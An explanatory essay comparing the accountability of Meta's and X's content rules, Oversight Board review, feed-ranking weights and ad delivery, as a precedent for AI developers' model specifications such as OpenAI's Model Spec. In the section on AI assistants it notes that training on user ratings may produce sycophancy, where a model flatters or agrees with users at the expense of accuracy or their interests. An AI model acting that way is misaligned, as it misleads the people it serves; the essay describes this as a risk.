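# Social-media content rules, ranking and advertising as a precedent for AI model specifications

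## Basic terms: content rules, ranking, advertising and AI specifications

Social-media companies publish detailed rules on what people may post, and users can appeal against many of the decisions made under those rules. The companies have disclosed much less about the software that ranks posts and selects advertisements, and outsiders have had fewer ways to challenge what it does. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to publish documents on how their models should behave. The platforms' record may be a precedent for them, indicating which parts of an AI company's conduct will come under public rules and which will remain a private matter.

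Any comparison with AI specifications has to start with what the platforms' rules cover. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has described its systems in enough detail that a reader can follow a single post through them.

### One post on a social network

Suppose a woman films a street protest and posts the video on Facebook. Whether the video may stay up depends on Meta's content rules, the published rules on what users may post and what happens when they break them. Meta's *Community Standards* apply worldwide to Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and Threads, and they cover AI-generated content too. Each section opens with the policy's aims, then lists what Meta prohibits and what it allows only under conditions, such as behind a warning screen or for adults. Meta also keeps up some content that breaks the standards if it considers the content newsworthy, after weighing the public interest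 against the risk of harm. This leaves room for judgment, but the woman can still read the rule and argue that it allows her video.

Whether her friends see the video depends on the ranking system, the software that decides which posts each user sees and in what order. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes the steps. When a friend opens Facebook, the software gathers posts from his friends, groups and Pages, leaving out any that Meta has flagged for breaking the Community Standards. A lightweight model narrows these to about 500. Other models (more than 100, according to Meta's longer explanation of Feed ranking) then predict how he will react to each post, for example whether he will scroll past it or click through to a linked website and stay there. The software uses these predictions to calculate a relevance score for each post, then orders the posts by score,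 with some adjustment for variety.

Many of these models' predictions are about engagement, which is measured user activity such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent. A company can optimize for engagement. Meta's inputs also include user surveys on whether a post was worth their time and predictions of whether a post is "problematic". If Meta predicts that a post is problematic, it may demote the post, which means showing it to fewer people without removing it.

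Meta's public Content Distribution Guidelines list the main grounds for demotion. Meta deliberately gives less detail about the signals it uses to identify problematic posts, because it says bad actors could exploit them. It also wrote in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) that there was a limit to what it could safely disclose. If the protest video reaches 40 people and the woman's videos usually reach 400, she cannot tell from that figure alone whether a model marked it as problematic or only predicted that her friends would not be interested.

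People who do not follow the video's author may also see it, through a separate system for suggested posts. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, that system excludes content that violates either the Community Standards or a further set of Recommendation Guidelines. Facebook can therefore allow a post without recommending it to people who do not follow its author.

The advertisement beside the video depends on who is watching. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes ad targeting, the advertiser's choice of who may be shown an advertisement, from ad delivery, the platform's choice of which people in that target audience actually see it.

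Delivery works through an auction. Instagram explains that for each opportunity to show an ad, Meta's software takes the ads whose audience includes the viewer and gives each a "total value score". The score combines the advertiser's bid, the estimated likelihood that this viewer will take the action the advertiser wants, and a measure of ad quality. The ad with the highest score is shown. A language school can thus win the slot over a shoe shop that bids more, if the models predict that the viewer is much more likely to sign up for a course than to buy shoes.

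Meta has published standards for the content of ads, and it restricts the categories that advertisers may use to target ads for credit, jobs and housing. Neither measure determines which of the permitted ads a given person sees. The Community Standards determine whether the protest video stays up, and Meta also applies them as a filter at the start of ranking connected posts. They contain no rule on how high the video should appear in a person's feed or what advertising Meta may sell beside it.

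### One question to an AI assistant

A question to an AI assistant, a product such as ChatGPT that answers in conversation, goes through a similar series of decisions. For example, a user on ChatGPT's free plan who is short of money might ask about paying for an upgrade.

The developer may have stated in advance what a good answer looks like. A model specification is a developer's published statement of how its AI models should behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) uses nearly this question as a worked example, in which the acceptable answer mentions that the free plan may still be enough.

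Writing a specification does not by itself make a model follow it. Developers shape behavior through training, in which they score a model's outputs and adjust its internal parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The training objective is the quantity that training pushes the model to increase, including any reward the developer computes from user feedback. This objective can favor behavior that differs from what the specification describes. If users tend to give better ratings to answers that agree with them, training on those ratings may produce sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

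OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behavior inconsistent with it. OpenAI treats such cases as serious bugs. The Model Spec includes some commitments about training intent, such as OpenAI's aim to optimize answers for user benefit and not for revenue. It leaves out the exact training recipe, so outside readers can see the commitment but not the training reward meant to implement it.

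OpenAI writes that the Model Spec describes the model and not the entire product, which also includes features such as memory, monitoring and policy enforcement. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe several decisions about the product. In January 2026, the company shortened the standard "thinking time" of one model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also shortened the extended setting by mistake and restored it on February 4. Also in January, it changed the default personality of another model by revising the system prompt, a standing instruction that OpenAI adds to conversations. It has also used a router, software that passes conversations showing signs of acute distress to a different model from the one the user selected.

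So when the user asks about the upgrade, the tone and speed of the answer depend partly on settings outside the model. If an advertisement appears with the answer, OpenAI's commitment to what it calls answer independence also applies, which means that advertisements do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives.

The parallel with the protest video is an inference from how the two kinds of product work and does not come from OpenAI's documents. It is most useful for comparing the ranking score with the training objective. A company chooses each of these quantities, and software then optimizes it across an enormous number of cases without anyone deciding them individually. The parallel is looser elsewhere. Facebook ranks posts that other people wrote, whereas the developer's own model generates the assistant's answer.

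### Specifications and usage policies

That difference in authorship is one reason to distinguish usage policies from model specifications. A usage policy is a developer's rules for what customers may do with its models. It is more like the Community Standards, because both set limits on what users may do. A model specification covers how the developer's own system should behave. The closest platform equivalent would be a public statement of how Feed should treat its users, with a promise to train the ranking models accordingly.

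OpenAI released its first Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it repeatedly, most recently in an update dated August 18, 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes the same type of document, which it calls a constitution. Both companies also have usage policies.

Enforcement also differs. OpenAI tries to train its models to follow the Model Spec and checks the result with evaluations, which are sets of test scenarios. For the usage policies, it relies on automated monitoring to detect possible violations by users. After human review, it may refer a case to law enforcement if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

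A specification may describe behavior that a model has not yet been trained to show, which makes it harder to hold the developer to the text. OpenAI says it usually writes the Model Spec to describe behavior between the present and three months ahead. An answer that conflicts with the text may therefore be a fault, or the model's training may not have caught up yet. Content rules are simpler in this respect because Meta applies its current rules to posts.

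### Six elements of formal accountability

A fixed standard makes it easier to compare systems as different as a feed and an assistant. The standard used here is formal accountability, which means the presence of six things.

1. A public rule, which people can read before a decision affects them. Lev-Ram (2018), in *Facebook Tries to Bring More Transparency to Opaque Set of Guidelines*, reported one example, Facebook's release of 27 pages of detailed community standards.

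2. Stated reasons, which tell the affected person why a decision went the way it did. Instagram's "Why you're seeing this ad" feature is a partial example. It gives details of whom the advertiser wanted to reach, which explains the targeting but not why this ad beat the others in the auction.

3. An appeal, through which the affected person can ask for a new decision. If Meta removes the protest video, the woman can ask the company to look at it again, and the company can put it back.

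4. Outside review, by someone other than the company's own staff. The Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review a selection of its content decisions, is the best-known case.

5. Enforcement data, which show how often a company applies its rules. Meta reports regularly on how much content it acts against for violating the Community Standards.

6. A legal duty, which a court or regulator can enforce. US law prohibits discrimination in housing advertisements, and as Ali and colleagues recount, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sued Facebook on the claim that its advertising platform encouraged and caused violations of the Fair Housing Act.

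One of these elements can be present without the others. Facebook responded to the housing lawsuit by saying the department had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery system created discrimination, and outsiders then had few ways to produce any. A legal duty is less useful when nobody outside the company can check whether the company is meeting it.

The accountability gap is the difference between the formal accountability of content rules and that of ranking and advertising. It is a crude measure of procedures. A company may publish a vague rule, or run an appeals process that almost never reverses a decision, and still score well on formal accountability.

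Meta's user controls and its descriptions of how ranking works should not be mistaken for accountability. Facebook users can snooze a friend, ask to see less of something or switch to a feed with the newest posts first. These options let viewers change their own feeds, but they don't give someone whose post is demoted any reasons or an appeal. Meta's pages on ranking describe how the software currently works, with a warning that the information may change. Meta can change its content policies too, as its *Policies* states, but anyone can check a decision against a policy while it is in force. A description of the software provides no such standard, because if the software changes, the description is merely out of date.

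### What an argument from precedent needs

Even if the accountability gap on platforms was large, AI developers will not necessarily reproduce it. To argue from precedent, one needs to identify the mechanism that produced the earlier outcome and have reason to think that it also operates in the new case. Resemblance between the two cases is a reason to look for a shared mechanism, but it does not establish that there is one.

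It is hard to establish what causes an outcome, even when the question is narrow and technical, as one of the experiments by Ali and colleagues shows. They had found that ads with identical targeting reached very different audiences depending on the image. Viewers might have caused this by clicking on some images and ignoring others, or Facebook's software might have classified the images and steered the ads from the start. To test this, the researchers made stereotypically male and female images more than 98% transparent, so that people saw only a blank white square while the image data remained in the file. Delivery still differed by a statistically significant margin. Because viewers could not tell the ads apart, their reactions were very unlikely to explain the difference, which left automated classification as the likely cause.

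Nobody can run an experiment on the history of an industry, so the evidence has to come from documents, the timing of events and comparisons between companies. More than one mechanism will usually fit that evidence, and the choice between them matters because each leads to a different prediction about AI developers. Perhaps platforms wrote detailed content rules because people notice and complain when their post disappears, but often do not when it sinks in the feed. Users likewise notice when an assistant refuses a request, but can easily miss a slightly flattering answer. On this account, developers would write detailed rules about refusals and say little about training objectives. If platforms instead wrote their rules mainly to reassure advertisers, the precedent would be most relevant to developers that sell advertising, and of little use for predicting what a subscription-funded company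 will do.

A prediction of this kind must also be falsifiable. The simplest version is that developers would leave the training objective out of their specifications altogether, and OpenAI's published commitment on revenue is already evidence against that.

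## How platforms' content rules became public and open to appeal

Facebook had detailed content rules for years before its users could read them. Users saw a short statement of principles, while moderators worked from much longer internal manuals.

In *The New Governors* (2018), the legal scholar Kate Klonick drew on interviews with people who had worked on moderation at the large platforms to describe how these manuals developed. Facebook's earliest moderators had about a page of instructions and otherwise went by their own sense of what was offensive. This became unworkable as the number of posts grew and Facebook took on moderators in many countries, because two people could disagree about the same photograph. Facebook therefore moved from broad standards to narrow rules. For example, the meaning of a standard such as an instruction to remove upsetting images depends on who is looking,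 while most people would apply a rule against images of exposed internal organs in the same way.

Lawyers strongly influenced the change. Klonick found that people trained in American law shaped the early policies and brought its assumptions about free speech to them. She compared the result to a legal system, with moderators applying written rules to facts much as judges do. Douek (2024) recounts in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* that Nicole Wong, deputy general counsel at Google, had so much influence over what stayed online that she was nicknamed "The Decider".

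A narrow rule is easier to publish, and to dispute, than a moderator's instinct, but Facebook kept its manuals internal until outsiders had seen them. In May 2017 the *Guardian* reported on more than 100 leaked training manuals, spreadsheets and flowcharts. In April 2018 Facebook published the 27 pages of enforcement guidelines that Lev-Ram reported on. It also began to let users appeal when it removed individual posts for nudity, hate speech or graphic violence. It published its first enforcement report in May 2018.

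In May 2018, a group of civil-society organizations and academics issued the Santa Clara Principles, which called on platforms to publish the number of posts they remove and accounts they suspend, tell each affected user the reason, and let users appeal to someone who had not made the original decision. Meta has still not settled that last point. The Oversight Board recommended that it stop reviewers from handling appeals against their own decisions, and Meta replied in January 2026 that it was considering whether this was feasible, according to *Oversight Board recommendations*, Meta's public table of its responses.

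Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, first suggested the Board in an interview in April 2018, a little over a week before he testified to Congress. He described it as a structure "almost like a Supreme Court". Douek does not think the timing was a coincidence. Facebook was trying to contain the damage from Russian influence operations and from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which the personal data of millions of users had been shared without their consent. The company announced the first Board members in May 2020, and they issued their first decisions in January 2021.

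### An Instagram post about breast cancer

One of those first decisions concerned a user in Brazil who posted images on Instagram in October 2020 to raise awareness of breast cancer symptoms. Some of the images showed a bare nipple, which Facebook's rules allowed for health awareness. But its automated system failed to detect the text in the images that made the purpose clear, and removed the post.

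For years Meta often failed to tell users which rule they had broken. The Oversight Board pressed it to do so in several cases, and since 2024 Meta has named the specific policy, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's review of its first five years. Since early 2025, users who commit a first less serious violation have also been able to choose between appealing and completing a short educational exercise to avoid a penalty on their account.

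The user can then appeal to Meta. In 2023 Meta began letting people explain the context of a post when they appealed. In February 2024 it received more than 7 million appeals against removals under its hate speech rules, and 80% of the users who appealed added an explanation. It is unclear how much these explanations help. Douek cites an earlier statement by Meta that only 2% of such information was useful.

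The Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) give users 15 days to take an eligible case to the Board after Meta rejects their appeal. The Board chooses which cases to hear. Before its selection committee votes, Meta reviews the shortlist and may remove ineligible cases, such as those that could expose the company to criminal liability, according to the Board's *Rulebook for Case Reviews and Policy Guidance* (2024). A panel of five members normally decides a case, and the whole Board reviews the draft decision.

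In the breast cancer case, Facebook admitted its mistake and restored the post after the Board took the case, then argued that the Board had nothing left to decide. The Board disagreed. It reasoned that the user and Facebook only had to disagree at the time the user exhausted Facebook's own appeals, since otherwise the company could avoid review of any case by reversing itself. The Board overturned the original removal and recommended that Facebook audit the accuracy of its automated systems and tell users when automation had moderated their posts.

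The Board's ruling on the post is binding, and Meta must carry it out within seven days unless doing so could break the law. Meta must also look for identical posts in a parallel context, but it acts on them only if it decides that it has the technical and operational capacity. The recommendations in the decision are advisory, as are any opinions on general policy that Meta requests. Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days, but it may decline to follow them.

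The advisory part of the breast cancer decision affected more people than the binding part. In response to it, Facebook deployed a new classifier, a model that sorts posts into categories, to recognize health content. As a result, over 28 days in 2023, about 1,000 more posts went to human reviewers instead of being removed automatically.

Douek points out that the charter provides no way to enforce the "binding" rulings, so they have force only as long as Meta agrees that they do.

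### What the Board can review

The Board's powers come from Facebook's *Oversight Board Charter* (2019) and the more detailed bylaws. Under the charter, it can instruct the company to allow or remove a post. It can also reverse a designation, such as a finding that a video is graphic and needs a warning screen. It has only the powers that the charter expressly grants.

Neither document gives users a way to appeal against the ranking of a post. The charter allows Meta, but not users, to ask the Board about treatment of content other than whether to allow or remove it, such as demotion. Meta could therefore ask whether it was right to demote the protest video described earlier, but the woman who posted it could not. In a case about removal, the panel may ask for figures on a post's reach and engagement, but Meta can decline if it decides that the Board does not reasonably need them.

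The June 2025 bylaws list appeals that users will be able to make "in the future". The bylaws come closest to covering demotion by including on that list posts that outside fact-checkers have rated false, because Meta demotes posts with that rating. Users could contest the rating only on the ground that the post was not eligible for fact-checking.

Advertisements are on the same list, along with groups, pages, profiles and events. In a January 2020 press call, Facebook's product manager for the Board said the company aimed to bring all the content types in the bylaws into scope "as quickly as possible". IBTimes India later reported that Facebook still had no time frame for adding ads. The bylaws treat ads as a type of content, so if ads do come into scope, a user could presumably contest whether Meta should have allowed an ad, but not how Meta delivered it.

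The Board's scope has also grown. At first, users could appeal only against removals, although Facebook (2020), in *Preparing the Way Forward for Facebook's Oversight Board*, already planned to allow appeals against posts it had decided to leave up. It did so in April 2021, as Rosen (2021) announced in *Users Can Now Appeal Content Left Up on Facebook or Instagram*. The scope later expanded to include warning screens and Threads. In 2024 Douek saw few signs of further expansion, but in 2026 the Board began a pilot on disabled accounts.

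The Board's first case about an account ban, which Meta referred, concerned an Instagram user with 70,000 followers who had threatened a journalist. The Board upheld the ban but raised "due process concerns", according to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*. Many of the more than 750 public comments came from people who said they had received no explanation or had been unable to appeal. The Board made suggestions but no formal recommendations, because this was a test case. In December 2026 the Board took another account case, about a user with fascist leaders in their profile picture and a racial slur in their account name, according to its announcement, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026).

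These additions all extend the Board's review of what Meta removes, labels or leaves up, but none gives users a right to challenge how Meta distributes the posts it allows. The Board cannot add that right itself, because Meta controls the relevant articles of the bylaws. Before changing them, Meta must consult the Board and get the consent of the managers who oversee the Board's administration. These rules protect the Board's existing powers better than they help it gain new ones, because Meta also needs two-thirds of the Board's members to agree before it removes a power already granted by the article on Meta's commitments.

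The Oversight Board can still comment on matters outside its case jurisdiction. Its co-chairs did not need a user appeal to issue a statement in October 2026, which was prompted by Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account and by elections in Brazil and elsewhere.

### Cross-check

The Board has influenced Meta's internal systems most through advice. The main example is its 2022 opinion on cross-check, a program that gave selected accounts extra review before Meta removed their posts. Meta asked for the opinion after a whistleblower revealed the program in 2021.

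Meta justified the extra review by saying that mistakes affecting prominent users do more damage because more people see their posts. When a moderator found that an ordinary user's post broke the rules, it came down, but a listed account's post stayed up while further reviewers looked at it. This could take days, when a post is usually spreading fastest, and backlogs stretched some cases to weeks or months. Meta admitted to the Board that "a lack of governance" had let some users escape enforcement altogether.

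Meta had told the Board that cross-check served its human rights commitments, but the Board concluded in December 2022 that the program appeared to be structured more directly to satisfy business concerns. It objected that Meta had chosen many of the protected users for their commercial value. It did not object to extra review itself, and has since recommended that Meta extend the protection to journalists in countries with little press freedom.

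The Board made 32 recommendations on cross-check. Meta changed how it compiles and audits the list of protected accounts, and it reported that 90% of the reviews created in the first half of 2023 took 96% less time to resolve than those in the previous six months. This self-reported figure measures speed, not whether the decisions were correct.

Cross-check also shows that readers cannot tell from published rules alone whether a company enforces them equally. Anyone could read the Community Standards during those years, but the public learned only through a leak that Meta was enforcing them differently for a list of favored accounts.

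### Assessments of the Board

Douek credits the Board with meaningful independence and with reforms that activists had sought for years without success, but her first criticism concerns scale. The Board received an average of 3,537 appeals a day in 2022. In the last quarter of that year, Meta took action on about 35.6 million pieces of content and received about 140,600 internal appeals each day. By these figures, about 2.5% of the people who appealed to Meta went on to the Board, which received about one appeal for every 10,000 pieces of content Meta acted on (0.01%, not the 0.0001% printed in her article).

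The Board decided very few of the cases it received. It issued 45 decisions in its first three years, often late, even though it had more than 20 part-time members and $280 million in funding commitments from Meta. By comparison, the US Supreme Court's nine justices issued 60 full opinions in a single term. No body of this kind could hear most appeals, so the Board's value has to come from its influence on rules and systems.

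Douek finds the Board's influence hard to judge. She argues that the Board has never properly explained how free speech principles designed to restrain governments should apply to a private company, and that it avoids definitive answers in the hardest cases. In its best-known case, the Board upheld Facebook's January 2021 suspension of Donald Trump but told the company to decide how long it should last. Douek also objects that the Board counts the recommendations Meta adopts without measuring whether they improve anyone's experience.

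The Board has since partly answered the last objection. It says Meta has implemented 75% of its more than 300 recommendations, and it reports some effects. After Meta agreed to allow a slogan against Iran's supreme leader, posts containing it rose by 29% across the same Instagram accounts, pages and groups. After Meta relaxed its rules on the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", the daily number of posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. These figures are better measures than adoption rates because they describe what people were able to post, but news events could also have contributed to both increases.

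The Board's supporters point out that it ruled against Meta 70% of the time in its first year. Since the Board picks its own cases, this rate is weak evidence of how often Meta is wrong in general, but it does count against the early prediction that the Board would merely approve whatever the company did. Supporters also see an advantage in the Board's recommendations being advisory, because Meta remains responsible for its own policies and cannot blame the Board for them.

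Gowder (2023), in *Actually Existing Platform Self-constraint … Up to a Point*, offers a qualified defense of the Board. He discloses that Facebook paid him to co-write a report on comparable institutions while it was designing the Board. Douek had argued in earlier work that the Board does not check Facebook's power if its actions remain in Facebook's best interests. Gowder replies that a company's long-term interests can match the public's even when its short-term interests do not. He therefore counts a body that stops executives from giving in to an angry politician or making a profitable exception as a real constraint, even if the company benefits in the end.

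Gowder's argument depends on Meta losing more by disobeying the Board than by complying, and he doubts that it reliably would. A court might enforce Meta's contract with the Board, or users and advertisers might punish the company, but he is not confident of either. He also notes a journalist's allegation that Meta lied to the Board about its cross-check program, which suggests that outsiders cannot monitor compliance well.

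Gowder's reasoning implies that the Board is most useful where the temptation to break the rules is greatest. He therefore supports Douek's proposal to let it review algorithmic recommendations and advertising, where short-term financial pressure is strong. Douek explains why these are outside the Board's scope by comparing Meta with authoritarian governments that allow courts real independence but keep them away from matters important to the regime. The comparison fits the Board's scope well, but it does not establish why Meta limited it that way. Another possible reason is that single posts are easier to judge than a ranking system.

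### The rule changes of January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta replaced its US fact-checking program with notes written by users, limited automated enforcement largely to severe violations, and loosened its policy on hateful conduct. The new policy allowed some previously prohibited claims, including allegations of mental illness based on sexual orientation or gender identity.

The Board had no power to block any of this. It can interpret the Community Standards and advise on them, but Meta writes them. In April 2025 the Board criticized Meta for announcing the changes hastily and without saying whether it had first assessed their effects on human rights. It asked Meta to make that assessment, to report on it every six months, and to remove the word "transgenderism" from the policy. In June 2025 Meta marked each of these requests "Assessing Feasibility", and its table still listed them that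 way a year later.

The published rules constrained Meta's decisions on individual posts but did little to stop the company from changing the rules. Amending the Board's charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the Board, but no comparable procedure protects the Community Standards.

Because both versions of the hateful conduct policy were public, critics could still compare them line by line and identify what Meta now allowed. A company that changed an unpublished manual or the weights in a ranking model would not face such specific criticism.

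### Content rules on the six elements

Meta's content rules, as applied to individual posts in 2026, have four of the six elements of formal accountability and part of the other two. They would score lower for disabled accounts.

| Element | Score | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Public rule | Present | Some internal criteria are broader than the public text |
| Stated reasons | Present | Meta has named the specific policy only since 2024 |
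| Appeal | Present | Reviewers may assess appeals against their own decisions |
| Outside review | Partial | The Board hears very few cases, and Meta controls its scope |
| Enforcement data | Present | Data on errors are incomplete |
| Legal duty | Partial | Duties vary by country |

In 2025 the Board found that Meta's internal criteria for identifying hate groups' symbols were much broader than its public explanation, so users could break a rule they could not read in full. Meta has also not published the accuracy figures that the Board requested for enforcement of its policy on violence and incitement.

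Outside review counts as partial because almost no user who loses an appeal at Meta will get a ruling from the Oversight Board. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons for their decisions and handle complaints. It also lets users take disputes to certified bodies, though these cannot impose a binding solution. Outside the EU, much of the system depends on Meta's voluntary commitments.

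## How engagement ranking works and what was disclosed about it

For years the large platforms gave only general descriptions of how they ranked posts in their feeds. Most of what outsiders know about the details comes from leaked Facebook documents and from code that Twitter (now X) has published since 2023.

### From predictions to a score

Once the software has collected candidate posts, its models estimate the probability that the viewer will take each of a list of actions on each post, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, which is a number the company has set for that action, and adds up the results:

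score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Actions that suggest the viewer dislikes the post, such as reporting it, have negative weights. The software then sorts the posts by score and applies any demotions.

A simplified example shows how much ranking depends on the weights. It uses made-up probabilities and counts only likes and replies, but the weights are real. A like has a weight of 0.5 throughout, and a reply has a weight of either 5 or 13.5. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives 5 as the basic figure in X's August 2026 code, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives 13.5 as the figure for 2023.

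| Post | Probability of a like | Probability of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 5 | Score if a reply weighs 13.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's wedding photo | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.250 | 0.335 |
| An argument about immigration | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.200 | 0.455 |

The photo ranks first with the lower reply weight and the argument with the higher one. The two scores are equal when a reply weighs 7.5. The order changes only because the company changed its view of how much a reply should count, since the viewer and the predictions are the same in both cases.

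A company can check a prediction by waiting to see whether the viewer replies, but it can't check a weight this way because the viewer's behavior doesn't show how much a reply is worth compared with a like. It can test which weights bring people back more often or improve satisfaction survey results, but it then has to decide which of those results it wants. Part of a weight's size is technical, since replies are much rarer than likes and need a larger weight to affect the score at all, and the rest depends on the company's judgment about what the feed is for.

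### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favor "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), especially between friends and family. It explained the goal but did not publish the weights it gave to different interactions. Those became public only after Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents in 2021. According to The Wall Street Journal (2021), Facebook's internal point system gave one point for a like, five for a reaction emoji or a reshare without text, and 30 for a "significant" comment or reshare. Multipliers adjusted the points according to the relationship between the people interacting.

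Facebook's staff had to set the ranking weights quickly. One internal note, described in a CNN report that KEYT carried, included the question of how to use "rigorous research and science" to do this in little more than a month. The staff surveyed tens of thousands of users and analyzed the company's own data, but they also relied on trial and error and their own judgment.

Facebook's weighting of emoji reactions shows how a reasonable judgment could go wrong. Nieman Lab (2021) reported that Facebook gave reactions five times the value of a like because they suggested that a post had made a stronger emotional impression. An angry face therefore counted as much as a heart, and the formula did not distinguish anger at the post from anger at the event it described. Zuckerberg had encouraged people to use the angry face on posts they disliked, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger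 five times weight of likes, documents show*. People who did so unknowingly helped spread those posts. In 2019, Facebook dropped a proposal to reduce the weight at the last moment, but it cut the weight to 1.5 times a like in 2020.

By late 2018 Facebook had received complaints about the new ranking. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, wrote to the company about a BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's news videos and articles on animals were reaching few people. Peretti was not a neutral witness, because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic.

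But Facebook's own researchers had similar concerns. The Wall Street Journal reported that they found misinformation, toxicity and violent content to be unusually common among reshared posts. It also reported that political parties in Europe had told Facebook the change was pushing them toward more negative messages. Their complaint fits a broader point made by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who has written on recommendation algorithms. He says people adapt their posts to what the ranking rewards, so a ranking weight affects what they write as well as the order in which others see it. US politicians, for example, learned to be less civil because uncivil posts received more attention.

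One remedy Facebook tested was to stop boosting posts that were likely to travel through long chains of reshares, at first only for civic and health content. In an undated internal post, Facebook staff proposed extending the change to all content in countries they considered at risk, because the software that recognized civic content missed much of it there. They planned to measure the effects on misinformation and inflammatory content, as well as on MSI and how often people opened the app. According to an internal memo reported by The Wall Street Journal, Zuckerberg was unwilling to apply the change broadly if it materially reduced MSI, the metric Facebook had introduced to improve the feed.

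According to Canal Meio, a Facebook spokesperson said the company had tested several versions of the ranking before launch and continually updated the formula. He said the goal of MSI was to encourage interactions between family and friends. The leaked documents are incomplete, and Gizmodo, one of the outlets that published them, called them "unfiltered, if fragmented". They are good evidence of what the weights were and what some employees believed about them, but weaker evidence of how much the 2018 change altered public debate, because many other things changed in those years.

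About three months after announcing MSI, Facebook published content rules detailed enough for users to dispute the removal of a single photograph, but it did not publish the numbers that affected the order of posts in every feed.

### The code that Twitter and X published

Twitter went further than Facebook when it released part of its recommendation code on March 31, 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. The code showed how the software gathered posts and combined predictions, but Fortune (2023) noted that the code relied on machine learning models that Twitter had not defined. Researchers at the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics said the release left out key parameters, the full set of features (the facts about users and posts that the models take as inputs), the trained models and the data. Outsiders could therefore see how Twitter combined the predictions but could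 not generate the predictions themselves.

The weights were easy to miss because the main repository showed them only as zeros. These were placeholders, according to the *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an individual's reading of the code, and the real values were in a separate file for the machine learning models. X could set each weight anywhere from −10,000 to 10,000 without releasing new software. The NYU researchers reported that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered counted as much as 75. In the later list used in the example above, a reply has 13.5 times the weight of a retweet, half the earlier figure. An analysis from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, noted that Twitter had already updated the file once since the release and that the published values would be useful only if the company kept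 updating them.

PPC Land reported that Musk promised in January 2026 to publish the code X uses to recommend ordinary posts and advertisements, and to do so again every four weeks with notes for developers. X released code on January 20, and X (2026) described a further update on May 15. In July, Musk promised to open the company's whole codebase. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, observed that his earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

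The next release, on August 13, 2026, made the public codebase 10 to 15 times larger and included the parameters that determine how the software weighs different signals, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. According to JOPR, whose author went through the code with the help of AI, the software makes about sixty predictions for each post. A repost has a weight of 1, a reply 5 and copying the link 20, while each second of expected viewing time adds 0.004. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* lists negative weights that include −31 for blocking the author, about −43 for choosing "not interested" and −234 for reporting the post.

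The formula uses the probability that the viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it has already received. Some readers divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. If the probability of a report is one in 10,000, the report term subtracts 0.0234 from the score, about as much as a 4.7% chance of a like would add. The post loses little with this viewer, however many other people have reported it, although reports may affect it through other systems.

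After adding up the terms, X's software makes several adjustments:

- It multiplies the score of a post from an account the viewer does not follow by 0.75, and does the same to replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow.
- It reduces the scores of further posts by the same author, to 62.5% for the second, 43.75% for the third and eventually 25%.
- It can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the fifteenth place.
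- It can rearrange the ranked posts so that advertisements appear only beside content that X considers safe for brands.

Like the weights, these rules are policies. X could have described a rule that favors small authors, or one that moves posts for the benefit of advertisers, in a public document that users could comment on. Instead, it adopted the rules as software settings and published them afterward.

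#### What outsiders could check

The reply weight is a good test of what the release allows outsiders to check. In September and October 2024, Ziv Epstein of Stanford and his co-authors collected the feeds of 715 American X users and surveyed them about their values. They found that the algorithm tended to amplify posts that conflicted with those values, and that this was especially evident in replies. According to Mint's *Not impressed with a political post on X?*, replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but had a disproportionate influence on what people saw next. Epstein described a loop in which users replied angrily to posts and the algorithm showed them more such posts. The study was observational, so it cannot show that the reply weight caused this pattern, and the researchers could not explain why the pattern was stronger for Democrats.

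Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely accepted the diagnosis. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger, and that X had since given it "a 15x boost" for posts by friends, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. But JOPR found that the published code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts by people who follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large, not 15. Outsiders could use the code to correct Bier's account of the boost, but to confirm his claim that ragebait has fallen by an order of magnitude, they would need X to release data on what people saw.

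The release also leaves out the systems that use Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI, to predict whether a post might break X's rules. X says publishing them would help people evade the rules or create spam. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, a comment from a German media research institute, expresses doubt that releasing part of the code provides clarity when Grok's role in prioritizing posts is uncertain. X let outside researchers train and run its scoring model before the August release, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). This is evidence that the published system works, but outsiders still can't verify that X's own servers run exactly the same system.

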